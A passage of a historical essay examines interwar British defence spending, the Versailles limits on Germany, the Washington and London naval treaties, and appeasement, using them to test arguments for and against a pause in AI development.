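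David Edgerton argues the opposite in *Myths of appeasement* (Prospect, 2006). He cites Ferris's finding that Britain spent more on defence in the 1920s than any other country, and Dick Richardson's conclusion that Britain did not disarm alone. In 1935, before rearmament was fully under way, the British navy was about as strong as the American navy and clearly stronger than the Japanese. Britain had six aircraft carriers, while the United States and Japan had four each. The navy's budget had fallen partly because the government was paying for a larger air force.

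Edgerton also disputes that the arms industry collapsed. It employed at least 84,000 people before rearmament. Even excluding warships, aircraft and sales within the empire, Britain was the world's largest arms exporter in 1929, 1930 and 1931, with between 19 and 28 per cent of the trade. Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, later gave the Royal Commission a figure of 11 per cent, but he had picked 1934, after Britain's share had dropped.

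Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same facts. Postan counts the disappearance of three great arms firms as a loss. Packard describes a reorganisation, led by Vickers, that left fewer companies but a fairly efficient core for emergency expansion. Edgerton calls Britain the leading tank power of the 1920s. Postan's account is consistent with this, since Britain later stopped buying tanks and most of its obsolete tanks in 1936 dated from the 1920s.

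The two sides also use different standards, with Postan comparing British forces to what a major war would require and Edgerton comparing them to other countries' forces. Premise 2 is about a rival's advantage, so Edgerton's comparison is more relevant. He quotes an earlier judgement by Peden that it would be hard to show Britain was worse off than Germany in 1932. The revised view has gained enough acceptance that the Council on Geostrategy, writing about British defence today, accepts that Britain's arms industry in the 1930s was "formidable".

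Still, Edgerton's totals do not refute Postan's point about the army. Carriers and export sales did not help a force that had no modern anti-tank gun until 1937. Those years of £2 million budgets would have hampered Britain if it had needed to send an army to France quickly.

### The limits on Germany

The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's military far more tightly than any budget restricted Britain's. It capped the army at 100,000 men and required soldiers to serve for 12 years and officers for 25. These long terms were meant to stop Germany from building up a reserve by giving large numbers of young men short periods of training. The treaty also banned tanks, poison gas and a general staff, and left the navy with six old battleships.

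An Allied commission oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of German artillery pieces and millions of rifles. It had the right to information about weapons stocks and factories, and it supervised the conversion of arms plants to civilian work. The German army obstructed the inspectors and hid weapons, but it could not hide enough to equip a large force.

The inspectors left in early 1927. The League of Nations could still order an investigation by majority vote, but never did. In June 1930 the last Allied occupation troops left the Rhineland, five years ahead of schedule. After that, the Allies would have had to send an army back into Germany to enforce the treaty.

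Germany did its most ambitious forbidden work in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no authority. From 1925 its army ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, which trained about 120 fighter pilots. A tank school called Kama, near Kazan, began courses in 1929. A few dozen German officers learned to command tanks there and tested prototypes that the army described as tractors. In return, the Soviets gained access to German training and technology. Germany closed both schools in 1933, after Hitler came to power.

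In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian revealed the secret military cooperation, and the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament. The inspectors still withdrew a few weeks later.

By 1933, Germany had pilots, tested designs and officers who had spent years preparing to lead a larger army. A German-controlled design office in the Netherlands had also kept up submarine expertise by working for foreign navies. In 1932, before Hitler took office, the army had adopted a plan to equip 21 divisions by 1938, three times the seven infantry divisions the treaty allowed. This supports premise 1, since even democratic Germany intended to exceed the limits.

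Germany had no tank units, no submarines in service and no air force capable of fighting a major power. More than a decade's worth of young men had received no military training. The Treaty of Versailles had prevented Germany from accumulating weapons and reserves, but it had been much less successful at stopping the spread of knowledge. That knowledge made it easier to achieve a breakout, a rapid build-up by a party that abandons a limit or secretly breaks it. An AI pause could have a similar weakness if it stopped companies from training large models while a rival continued the research behind them.

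### The failure at Geneva

Germany complained, fairly, that the general disarmament foreseen at Versailles had not happened. It demanded equal rights, meaning that the other powers should either disarm to its level or let it rearm towards theirs. France had a smaller population than Germany and feared a German recovery, so it wanted guarantees of help before it gave up any of its military superiority.

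France had reason to be wary of promises of help. In 1919 Britain and the United States offered to defend it against German attack, but the offer lapsed when the US Senate did not ratify it. Britain then turned down two League schemes, in 1924 and 1925, that would have bound members to help a victim of aggression. Jackson's *France and the Problems of Security and Disarmament* describes how French policy moved in these years from traditional alliances towards multilateral security pacts and international law. This made France more dependent on the kind of commitment that Britain disliked.

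France and Britain both came to Geneva saying they had already made their share of cuts. In July 1931 a French memorandum declared that France's forces were at "the lowest point consistent with her national security" and that further cuts would require further guarantees. A year later, according to Hansard (1932), the British government said it had reduced its army to the minimum needed to keep order and defend its overseas possessions.

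At the conference in February 1932, France proposed putting heavy weapons, including bombers and large warships, at the League's disposal. In June the American president, Herbert Hoover, suggested cutting land forces by about a third and abolishing tanks, bombers and heavy mobile guns. His plan was simple and popular, but it gave France no guarantee of its security. Germany stopped attending that summer and returned only after the other main powers agreed in December that it should have equal rights within a system that provided security for everyone. The agreement included both the equality Germany had asked for and the security France had asked for, but did not settle which would come first.

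By the time negotiators returned to that question, Hitler was chancellor. On 7 March 1933 Germany and Italy voted against a European pact of mutual assistance. Britain would not commit to more than the 1925 Locarno agreement, in which it had guaranteed the border between France and Germany. Later that month MacDonald presented a draft treaty with numerical limits, including 200,000 soldiers each for France, Germany and Italy in Europe. This would have let Germany legally double its army. In October, however, Britain and France backed a revised version in which Germany would undergo several years of supervision before the others disarmed. Hitler used this as his reason for leaving the conference and the League.

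Historians disagree about who was most to blame. The older view is that France was the obstacle, but Davies argues in *France and the World Disarmament Conference* that France made more concessions than any other great power. Kitching's *Britain and the Geneva Disarmament Conference* is more critical of Britain, arguably the only country that could have mediated between France and Germany. This criticism is serious because Britain refused to offer France any guarantee beyond Locarno. But a further guarantee would have been expensive, and Britain had kept its army too small to make one convincing.

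Webster, in *From Versailles to Geneva*, distinguishes several kinds of interwar disarmament and concludes that each one succeeded or failed according to the political will and self-interest of the major powers. In *The Transnational Dream*, Webster (2005) points out that a fairly small and stable group of people sat on the League's many disarmament bodies. These negotiators knew each other, but they were still bound by what their governments wanted.

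The Geneva conference gives some support to premise 5, that no agreement can bind the rival. It produced no treaty, so it does not show whether Germany would have kept or broken one. An earlier German government might have accepted terms that Hitler rejected, although he could also have repudiated any agreement he inherited. The conference gives no support to premise 2, because France had refused to give up its military superiority without guarantees and still had the strongest army in western Europe when Germany walked out.

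### What restraint cost

If Britain had kept its defence budget at the 1921–22 level, it would have spent a little over £300 million more over the next eleven years, at 1938 prices, based on the planned figures in the table. That is less than the £382.5 million it spent on defence in 1938–39 alone, according to Crafts, when it was rearming.

Much of that money would also have gone on tanks and aircraft that were obsolete by 1936 and of little use against Germany. Spending on factories, designers and skilled workers would have been useful for longer, and Postan's criticism is strongest there. But some of that capacity could be maintained cheaply. In the lean years the Air Ministry shared out its small orders among about 16 aircraft firms, and Postan considered the resulting ties with industry "most valuable" later on. By 1940 Britain was building about 50 per cent more aircraft than Germany,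 according to figures that Prospect takes from the historian Richard Overy.

Germany's later advantage came overwhelmingly from its military spending after 1933. That spending was roughly 1 per cent of national income in 1932 and roughly 15 to 20 per cent in 1938. The secret schools gave Germany a better start, and British and French caution gave it time, but neither could have produced such a large army and air force without the money.

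Germany also fits poorly with the view that restraint leaves a country permanently behind. It was under tighter arms limits, and for longer, than any other major power, yet within six years of Hitler taking office it was ready to start a European war. It could rearm this quickly because it still had a large industrial economy and its government was willing to spend.

British restraint did more damage after the danger was visible than before. The Cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule in March 1932, and Hitler took power ten months later. Yet planned defence spending rose by only about 8 per cent in real terms between 1932–33 and 1934–35, and the government did not announce a major expansion of the air force until July 1934.

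## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties are a better test of premise 5, that no agreement can bind the rival, than the Geneva conference. In 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships. They extended the limits in 1930 and largely kept to them until the end of 1936, even though for most of that time Japan's planners saw war with the United States as inevitable.

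### The bargain at Washington

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battle cruisers. The United States was building the fleet President Woodrow Wilson had wanted, one equal to any in the world. Japan planned eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers.

Britain first tried limiting its naval construction alone. According to John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), it cancelled three large ships at the end of the war. Lord Grey, its ambassador in Washington, was convinced that the Americans would follow the example. They kept building, and by early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to build as well. Unilateral restraint failed here, as expected under premise 1, but a negotiated agreement succeeded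 about a year later.

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to give up. The table compares his proposal with the result. The tonnages given up come from *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, and the limits come from the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018).

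| Country | Hughes's offer | Tons to give up under the offer | Tons given up under the treaty | Limit on capital ships (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 new ships, 15 old | 846,000 | 771,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 4 new ships, 19 old | 583,000 | 591,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 15 new or planned ships, 10 old | 449,000 | 415,000 | 315,000 |
| France | none | none | none | 175,000 |
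| Italy | none | none | none | 175,000 |

British and Japanese naval leaders had assumed that any deal would let the Americans finish most of their new ships. Hughes's offer to scrap those ships was hard to refuse, but negotiating the details took three months.

Japan had almost finished the battleship Mutsu and would not give it up. In return the United States completed two more ships and Britain won the right to build two new ones. Japan's admirals also wanted a limit of 70 per cent of the American tonnage but got 60. In exchange, Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific, so an American fleet crossing the ocean would have nowhere nearby to resupply. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, adds that American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and could confirm what terms Japan would accept.

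The five powers signed these terms in February 1922:

- They would start no new capital ships for ten years, apart from the agreed exceptions. After that they could replace a ship once it was 20 years old.
- No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.
- Aircraft carriers had their own limits of 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy.
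- Cruisers, the next size down, could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. The treaty set no limit on their number.
- The powers would build no new fortifications on various Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Hawaii, Singapore and Japan's home islands were exempt.
- The treaty would run until the end of 1936, and a party that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice.

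*The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped or cancelled a total of 66 capital ships. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so governments relied on their naval attachés, on published information and on the difficulty of hiding a ship that took years to build. They did not monitor each other especially well. CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, describes an American naval intelligence office with piles of clippings it never used.

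### Cruisers, submarines and two more conferences

The treaty saved money. Congress cut American naval spending to about a sixth of its wartime level, and Japan's prime minister told his parliament that the country would have "a little surplus for the future".

Naval competition moved to the ships the treaty left out, although Hughes had said the treaty would absolutely end the naval race. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, while the United States had 155,000. Japan also had 72 destroyers built since the war, compared with 12 for the United States. These figures come from Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy. The Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers to stand in for the battleships it could not have. France and Japan also built submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets.

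Maurer accepts that the treaty encouraged this substitution, but points out that the cruiser competition was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been. Some of the substitution also helped the United States, which had supposedly lost by the treaty. The treaty allowed each country to turn two capital-ship hulls into carriers, and the United States converted two unfinished battle cruisers into the Lexington and the Saratoga. Hoffman argues that these forerunners of the American wartime carrier fleet existed only because of the treaty, since the navy would have preferred battleships.

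In 1927 the three powers met at Geneva, separately from the League's disarmament talks, to limit smaller warships. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers to protect its empire's trade routes, while the Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratio to every class of warship. The two delegations quarrelled openly over the size, guns and number of cruisers, and neither President Calvin Coolidge nor Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin stepped in to save the talks.

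The Depression gave all three governments another reason to economise. In the London treaty of 1930 they extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936 and also limited smaller ships. Japan accepted about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The Americans also agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers slowly, which kept Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage above 70 per cent of theirs until 1935. France and Italy could not settle their rivalry and did not accept the new limits.

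The London treaty slowed Japan's naval building. Hoffman reports that in 1930 and 1931 Japan's building programmes fell to their lowest level since the First World War. But Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had to override the navy's general staff and seek the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks after he succeeded, a gunman shot him, and he died of his wounds months later. The treaty's opponents then gradually drove its supporters out of the navy's senior posts.

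### Cheating and withdrawal

Japan understated the weight of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons each. The United States did something similar with the Lexington and the Saratoga, each about 3,000 tons over the limit. The extra weight allowed for more armour, guns or fuel, but it did not add ships, and Hoffman finds no sign that it decided any battle.

The R Street Institute fairly warns that AI has nothing like naval tonnage to count, but tonnage was itself hard to check. Governments could count each other's cruisers but not weigh them. The treaties survived errors of up to 30 per cent on individual ships because an overweight cruiser still added only one ship to a fleet. An AI agreement could likewise survive undetected cheating only if small violations brought small advantages.

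Japan laid down the battleship Yamato in 1937, after the treaty limits had expired, though critics often list the ship among Japan's violations. At 72,000 tons, it was twice the size the treaties had permitted. Japan began designing it in 1934, while the limits still applied. This design work was legal, and it gave Japan a head start on its rivals once it was free to build.

In 1934 Japan demanded the right to as large a navy as Britain or the United States, and in December it gave two years' notice to end the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936. The remaining powers signed a treaty that limited the size of ships and guns but dropped the limits on total tonnage (Naval Gazing, 2019). The Washington and London limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

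### The agreement with Germany

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935 let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. The limit for submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned, was 45 per cent, or equality with Britain if Germany decided it needed that many. British admirals were also worried about Japan, and wanted to know how large a German fleet to plan for.

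The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 allowed Germany a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's. Germany kept to that limit while it was convenient, but it declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons when the true figure was nearly 42,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, although the German fleet was still well below the limit. The limit had restrained Germany very little, because German shipyards could not have built much faster.

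The Anglo-German agreement is better evidence for premise 5 than the Washington treaty is. Germany signed because it gained something at once, cheated on the details and left when it wanted to. But Britain did not lose its lead at sea by signing, and Germany went to war with a surface fleet far too small to challenge the British one.

### Whether the treaties prevented a race

The main argument for the treaties is that they prevented a battleship race for about 15 years. The ships being built in 1921 were much larger than those of the Anglo-German race before 1914. Britain's newest battle cruiser, the Hood, displaced over 40,000 tons, and the Admiralty had designed successors of 48,000. Hector Bywater, a naval writer of the time, thought the Anglo-German race "a mere bagatelle" compared with what Britain, the United States and Japan were planning.

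Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, gives the treaty much less credit, arguing that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. Britain had adopted the Ten Year Rule, Congress was cutting the American navy, and Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister, said he could not build his planned fleet and wanted to scrap the plan "when given a chance". If that is right, an AI agreement would work only among developers who were going to stop anyway.

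Maurer's chapter answers a similar argument by Bruce Berkowitz, who wrote that the treaty may have been "irrelevant". The British had already failed to get a naval agreement in 1919. Their prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought so little of the conference's chances that he stayed at home. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who helped plan the American offer, did not believe that either Britain or Japan would accept it. Timing also mattered. Maurer estimates that with another year of work, five more American battleships and two battle cruisers would have been over half finished, and politicians would have found them much harder to scrap.

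Maurer's argument is stronger. All three governments wanted to save money, but none was willing to fall behind to do so. Britain had stopped building on its own and was about to start again. A treaty is useful in that situation, where each side would like to stop if the others did.

Costlow and the Maurers agree that Britain and Japan signed because they expected to lose a race against American industry. President Warren Harding planned to use this, telling a journalist that he would talk sweetly at first, but that if the others refused, the United States would go all out in a race. The Maurers conclude that rivals accept limits when they fear American power, and that the United States should therefore strengthen its forces now, including in AI, to make agreements possible later. Their argument is a stronger objection to a unilateral pause than premise 5, because it treats an agreement as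 achievable and warns against giving away the means of getting one.

The Japanese case is also relevant to Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion of China's motives for wanting limits on AI. Katō told colleagues that it would be to Japan's advantage to keep the stronger powers "tied down" to the ratio, yet Japan kept its battleship fleet within the treaty limits for as long as they lasted. A country can sign for selfish reasons and still comply, as long as it thinks the alternative is worse. By the mid-1930s Japan's naval leaders no longer thought it was, because they had decided that America's industrial strength mattered little if its politicians would not pay for ships.

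### Whether the treaties weakened the democracies

Critics of the treaties argue that they made Britain and the United States complacent, so that both fell behind. Costlow blames the expectation of further limits as much as the legal limits themselves. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next conference might order scrapped, and the Admiralty found it awkward to ask for more carriers while politicians were talking of deeper cuts. Japan did not hold back when America built slowly, and may have been tempted to try to catch up. In September 1941 Japanese officials warned in a government paper that the American navy would overtake Japan's within about a year, which gave Japan a reason to attack soon.

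But the United States never built up to the limits while they lasted, so the limits cannot be what held back its shipbuilding. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, well below what the treaties permitted. President Herbert Hoover requested no new ships. The treaty let the United States fortify Hawaii, but the government spent almost nothing on doing so. In 1936 Japan had filled nearly all of its carrier allowance, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons short of its own.

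Hoffman also notes that before the conference Congress rejected Wilson's plan to double the 1916 programme, slowed work on the ships already approved, and cut the number of sailors below what the existing fleet needed. He concludes that without the treaties the American navy would have been no larger, while the Japanese navy probably would have been larger. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930 and was secretary of war during the Second World War, likewise blamed the shortage of ships on Congress and the president, backed by the public.

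This refutes the claim that the legal limits disarmed America, but it does not fully answer Costlow's point about expectations. Dingman thinks hopes of another conference may well have led to one of the cuts in cruiser building in the 1920s. It is hard to say how much such hopes mattered, because Congress disliked naval spending before the treaty and would have found other reasons to refuse it afterwards. The charge fits Britain even less well, since in the five years after the Washington treaty Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined.

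The criticism is stronger for the years after 1934. President Franklin Roosevelt persuaded Congress that year to approve more than a hundred ships, but the buildup to the treaty limits was to take eight years. Even in 1936, when Japan was leaving the treaty system, the United States did not plan to reach those limits until 1942. The Maurers say that Roosevelt still hoped restraint would draw Japan back into talks, and in an earlier chapter Maurer calls the attempt to preserve the system in the 1930s a "serious strategic blunder". The United States made poor use of Japan's notice period, but by 1939 it had more warships under construction than Japan did.

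This suggests that a mutual pause in AI may be more dangerous after a party gives notice of withdrawal than while everyone complies. A government that responds to notice by being more patient can lose the time the notice period was meant to give it.

### How much depended on politics

Political scientists who studied the treaties after the Cold War gave more weight to relations between the powers than to the treaties' terms. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* (2021), by the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman, summarises the work of two of these scholars. Robert Kaufman stressed the "primacy of politics" and concluded that arms limitation fails unless political relations improve to match. Emily Goldman contrasted the Cold War treaties, which concentrated on weapons, with the interwar ones, which also tried to settle the disputes that led the powers to arm. Alongside the naval limits,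 the Washington conference produced agreements to respect China's territory and to consult in a Pacific crisis.

The agreements on China broke down first, when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and the naval limits lasted another five years. That order of events supports Kaufman and Goldman's view, since the naval treaties did nothing to stop the conflict over China and could not survive it for long.

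"Good relations" is too generous a description of the 1920s. When Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, a leading opponent of the treaty, declared that war with America had begun that day. Japan's defence policy came to treat such a war as inevitable while the navy was still observing the limits. Japan stayed in the treaties because a series of civilian governments, and one unusually powerful admiral, thought the country could not afford an arms race. The treaties depended more on these leaders prevailing in Tokyo than on trust between the countries.

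So premise 5 is too strong as a general claim about rivals. Japan was an ambitious power whose navy was preparing to fight the United States, yet for nearly 15 years an agreement limited it in the weapons that mattered most to both sides. The agreement did not outlast the politicians who wanted it, and no clause could have changed that.

### Naval tonnage and the fear of a surge

People debating AI have also used the naval treaties to test what happens when a pause ends. Some fear an "overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause in AI development, so that capabilities jump when development resumes. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of other technologies and found no good precedent.

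Someone in the LessWrong discussion of the post suggested the Washington treaty. The powers had stopped building battleships, and after the limits ended the United States built warships at an enormous rate. Heninger then looked at the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The data seemed to show a surge after the interwar period for the United States and perhaps for Italy. They showed none for any other great power, including Britain and Japan, which had accepted the same halt.

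Heninger soon stopped trusting the data. Bean, who writes the Naval Gazing blog under that name, pointed out that the figures mixed warships with supply vessels, and active ships with those in reserve. Some numbers seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger could find no series for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two. He also doubted that good figures would settle much, because the size of a navy depends mostly on how threatened a country feels and how much it decides to spend.

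The commenter who had proposed the example replied that only aircraft carriers mattered. Aircraft had kept improving while America built few ships, so each new carrier was far more powerful when building resumed. The commenter counted a small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a full-sized one and calculated that the American carrier force grew more than eightfold during the war. Another participant objected that carriers were more vulnerable than this implied, and that the United States would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan, with or without a treaty.

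The second participant is right about the cause. The treaties did not stop America from building carriers. It still had more than 50,000 tons of unused allowance in 1936, and most of the growth came after Pearl Harbor, five years after the limits had lapsed. The commenter's point about aircraft is still good, because a pause on one component leaves people free to improve the others. The commenter expected something similar if governments capped the computing power used to train any one AI model. Developers might link 10 to 100 smaller models, each under the cap, into a system that did much of what a larger one could do, much as navies turned to cruisers when the 1922 treaty limited battleships.

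Battleships make a better test than carriers or total tonnage because they are the ships the powers stopped building. When the limits ended, Japan went straight to battleships twice the old maximum size, which looks like a leap, but it finished only two. The United States built ten, fewer than the 15 unfinished battleships Hughes had offered to scrap in 1921, and kept them small enough to fit through the Panama Canal.

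## Appeasement and rearmament, 1935 to 1939

Britain had been rearming for nearly two years when the naval limits expired at the end of 1936. It made its most famous concession, at Munich in September 1938, during the largest peacetime rise in defence spending in its history. The popular story that the democracies disarmed and appeased at the same time merges two policies from different periods.

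"Appeasement" was a respectable word at first. According to Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, it meant settling grievances by negotiation, and not necessarily from weakness. The Foreign Office applied it to the Locarno agreement in 1927. In 1936 Churchill praised a speech in which the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, named "the appeasement of Europe" as his objective.

### What the government did, and why

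Britain had three possible enemies and could not afford to prepare fully for all of them. In spring 1934 the government's Defence Requirements Committee decided to concentrate on Germany and to appease Japan and Italy, according to the Council on Geostrategy. The committee planned to deter Germany by building a large air force.

Britain's policy changed publicly with a government paper on defence in March 1935. Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister again that June, declared, "Our attempt to lead the world towards disarmament by unilateral example has failed." An opponent of a unilateral AI pause could use the sentence unchanged, but it marked the end of Britain's restraint in arms, three and a half years before Munich.

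| Year | Britain (£ million) | Britain (% of national income) | Germany (billion Reichsmarks) | Germany (% of national income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 113.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 1935 | 136.9 | about 3 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1936 | about 187 | about 4 | 10.8 | 13 |
| 1937 | 262 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 13 |
| 1938 | 382.5 | 7.7 | 17.2 | 17 |
| 1939 | – | about 22 | 30.0 | 23 |

The British figures up to 1938 are for financial years starting in April. Most come from Engelsberg Ideas, and the amount for 1935 comes from *Rearmament to the Rescue?* (Crafts and Mills, 2012). The amount for 1936 is the four-year total of £968 million in Hansard (1948) minus the amounts for the other three years. The British percentages for 1935 and 1936 are estimates based on national income in the other years. The German figures come from a student journal, *Populo Spring 2019* (2019), and other estimates differ somewhat.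 The British percentage for 1939, from History Learning Site (2012), is rough and includes four months of war.

Britain more than tripled its defence spending in four years, but Germany spent more than twice as large a share of its income in every year before the war. Britain could have done more. Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) recounts that in July 1936 Churchill, then out of office, suggested devoting up to 30 per cent of industrial capacity to arms production under a state of emergency. The government preferred a programme that industry could sustain under peacetime conditions. In February 1937 it announced that it would spend at least £1,500 million over five years and took powers to borrow £400 million of that.

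The Treasury had a strategic reason to rearm slowly. It expected Britain to win a long war through blockade and economic strength, as it believed Britain had won the First World War, so it did not want to exhaust the economy before the fighting started. It worried less about the cost of borrowing than about shortages of skilled workers and factories. In *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*, Tooze calls the slow response "not a bug but a feature" of British strategy, which relied on a balanced economy and advanced naval and air forces.

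Ministers also feared bombing. In 1937 the Air Staff estimated that 60 days of air attack would kill 600,000 people in Britain. German bombing killed fewer than 24,000 there in the last four months of 1940. British leaders had made concessions partly because of an expert forecast that greatly exaggerated what a new technology would do, and opponents of an AI pause could cite this more than they do. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the British feared a rival's bombers and had no reason to fear their own.

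Chamberlain, as chancellor of the exchequer until 1937 and then as prime minister, first hoped that a bomber force would deter Germany. When British aircraft production fell behind Germany's, he gave priority to air defence and delayed the army's preparations to fight in Europe. The army's share of defence spending fell from about a third in 1934 to a little over a quarter in 1938, based on the army figures in Hansard (1938).

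### Munich

German troops marched into Austria in March 1938, which left Czechoslovakia with a new and open frontier to defend. On 22 March the British Cabinet considered a paper from the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The paper concluded that nobody could stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, and that only a long war might liberate the country afterwards. Chamberlain and his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, proposed that Britain and France press the Czechs to make large concessions over the Sudetenland.

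One minister, unnamed in the minutes, objected. He agreed that Britain was badly short of aircraft and guns, but he asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" He thought that within a couple of years Germany could draw on the resources of eastern Europe and would no longer need to fear a long war. According to *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022), his colleagues replied that in two years the air force would have up-to-date aircraft. That was true, but it did not address whether Britain would be any stronger relative to Germany.

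Hitler's demands grew through the summer, and in September Chamberlain flew to Germany three times to negotiate. Czechoslovakia mobilised on 23 September and had more than a million troops under arms within five days, according to The Smart Set's *Before It's Too Late*. At Munich a week later, Britain and France agreed to give Germany the Sudetenland. The Czechs took no part in the conference, and they lost their border fortifications along with the territory.

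In March 1939 Germany seized Bohemia and Moravia, the western half of what was left of Czechoslovakia. Few of the people there were German, so Hitler could no longer claim that he only wanted to unite Germans. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence, doubled its own part-time Territorial Army and introduced conscription. On 23 August Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, and nine days later it invaded Poland.

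### British defences in 1938 and 1939

The Munich crisis forced Britain to deploy its home defences, which were in a poor state. The table compares them with those of a year later, using figures from *The Eve of the War*, a chapter of the British official history.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter squadrons ready for war | 29 | 39 |
| Squadrons with modern Hurricanes or Spitfires | 5 | 26 |
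| Fighters in stored reserve | none | about 300 |
| Radar | partial cover from the Wash to Dungeness | all 20 main stations working, none yet for low-flying aircraft |
| Modern heavy anti-aircraft guns | about 50 | 425 |
| Barrage balloons deployed in London | 142 | 444 |
| Divisions planned for France at the start of a war | 2 | 4 |

Even the five modern squadrons of 1938 could not fight at high altitude, because their guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. By September 1939 Britain was building more aircraft each month than Germany, though production was still low compared with later in the war. Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, recalled in The Gazette that the factories were making about two Hurricanes and two Spitfires a day when war began.

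Historians disagree about how much of this improvement Munich made possible. The official history describes "new energy" after the crisis and reports that output of the two modern fighters was soon about a quarter above forecast. Murray (2014), a military historian, calls the next six months wasted. The Cabinet ordered more fighters only by extending a two-year contract to three years, and Chamberlain resisted giving the army more money until late February 1939.

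These accounts are compatible. In spring 1938, months before Munich, the government had told the Air Ministry to order nearly every aircraft that industry could build, and many of the fighters delivered in the year after Munich resulted from decisions made before the crisis. Britain used the extra year to rearm, but Chamberlain did little after Munich to speed up rearmament.

### How historians have judged Chamberlain

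The case against Chamberlain began with *Guilty Men*, which three journalists wrote in a few days in the summer of 1940 under the name Cato. They accused him of trusting Hitler and failing to rearm adequately. Britain was facing invasion, and its army had just escaped from Dunkirk without most of its equipment, so readers were ready to believe them. The book also drew on the Labour Party's complaint that British governments had let Japan take Manchuria and Italy take Ethiopia.

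The spending figures are the main evidence against the charge about rearmament. Peden adds that Britain won the Battle of Britain with aircraft that Chamberlain's government had ordered. The government may still have spent the money badly. The historian Greg Kennedy considers Chamberlain the worst of Britain's interwar strategic policymakers, because he chose cheap air power that could do little and left the navy too weak to defend the empire.

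Churchill argued in *The Gathering Storm* (1948) that appeasement encouraged aggression, and that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could "easily" have stopped Hitler in 1938. Britain and France went to war a year later without the Soviets, against a Germany that had absorbed Czechoslovakia's resources. Churchill drew on testimony from the Nuremberg trials, captured German documents and private contacts, according to the International Churchill Society.

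Later historians found that Churchill had been less consistent than his book suggested. He supported appeasing Italy over Ethiopia in 1935, accepted the German occupation of the Rhineland in 1936, and was still willing to consider colonial concessions to Germany in December 1937. John Charmley argued that building up the air force as fast as Churchill wanted would have filled it with aircraft obsolete by 1940. Donald Watt doubted that a firm British stand in 1938 would have led German officers to overthrow Hitler. These criticisms mostly concern whether Churchill had always been right, not whether he was right about 1938.

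In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), A. J. P. Taylor attacked Churchill's account. He argued that informed people in Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles had wrongly denied self-determination to Germans in eastern Europe, and that Chamberlain therefore acted at Munich out of principle rather than military weakness. Taylor also thought it inconceivable that the Soviet Union would have fought to preserve the existing borders, so in his view Churchill's grand alliance was never possible.

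Later historians shared Taylor's doubts about the alternatives more than his emphasis on principle. After 1967 the government kept its files closed for 30 years instead of 50, so historians could read what ministers had said to one another. The papers contained frequent references to shortages, Treasury warnings and the danger of fighting Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament, found that the Chiefs of Staff and the public had substantially supported appeasement. By the 1980s revisionists such as Charmley and David Dilks were describing appeasement as a rational policy of settling legitimate German grievances while rearming at a pace the economy could bear.

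Their critics answered that explaining a decision does not justify it. Zara Steiner accepted that Chamberlain faced severe strategic problems, but thought he relied too much on diplomacy because he misread Hitler's character. Niall Ferguson, who now argues for détente over AI, dismissed the economic case for limited rearmament and argued that Britain should have conscripted the unemployed and fought a preventive war. Peden points out that even John Maynard Keynes, the economist most associated with government borrowing, thought in 1937 that borrowing for rearmament might cause inflation.

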